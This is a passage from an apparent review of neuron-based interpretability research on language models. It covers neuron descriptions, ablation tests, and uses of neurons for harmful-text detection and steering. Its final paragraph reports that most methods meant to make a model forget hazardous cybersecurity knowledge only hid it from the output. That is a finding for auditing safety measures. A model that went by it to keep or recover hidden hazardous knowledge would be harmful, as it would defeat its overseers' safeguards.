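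In November, Goodfire published more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of another Qwen model. The study defined a neuron's job by which other neurons drive it and which use its output, so the result depends less on a reader's sense of what belongs together. Most neurons had one job, or one that mattered far more than the others, though some did have several. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron. Using only that description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

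This test is easy to pass. If a neuron responds to Colorado, the vague description "American places" would still distinguish the passages that activate it from most random text. Predicting the neuron's activation on each token from its description is harder. When Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, they reversed 73% of the damage that could be repaired this way.

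They also switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations for each input, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They take this to mean that the strong activations, which are easier to describe, account for most of the model's performance. But a small rise in average loss can hide a large drop in a specific ability. When Merullo and colleagues removed the flat components from a model's weights, it became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text but could no longer recite most of the passages it had memorized. Weak activations might likewise matter for rare facts or exact wording without affecting the average much.

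Neurons have done moderately well on the kind of practical test that sparse autoencoders failed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by reading their descriptions and the passages that activate them, without any training. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

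Shone and Dunlap also compared neurons before and after other researchers tried to make a model forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they examined appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The models' wrong answers did not reveal this, but changes in particular neurons helped show how the methods kept the knowledge from reaching the output.
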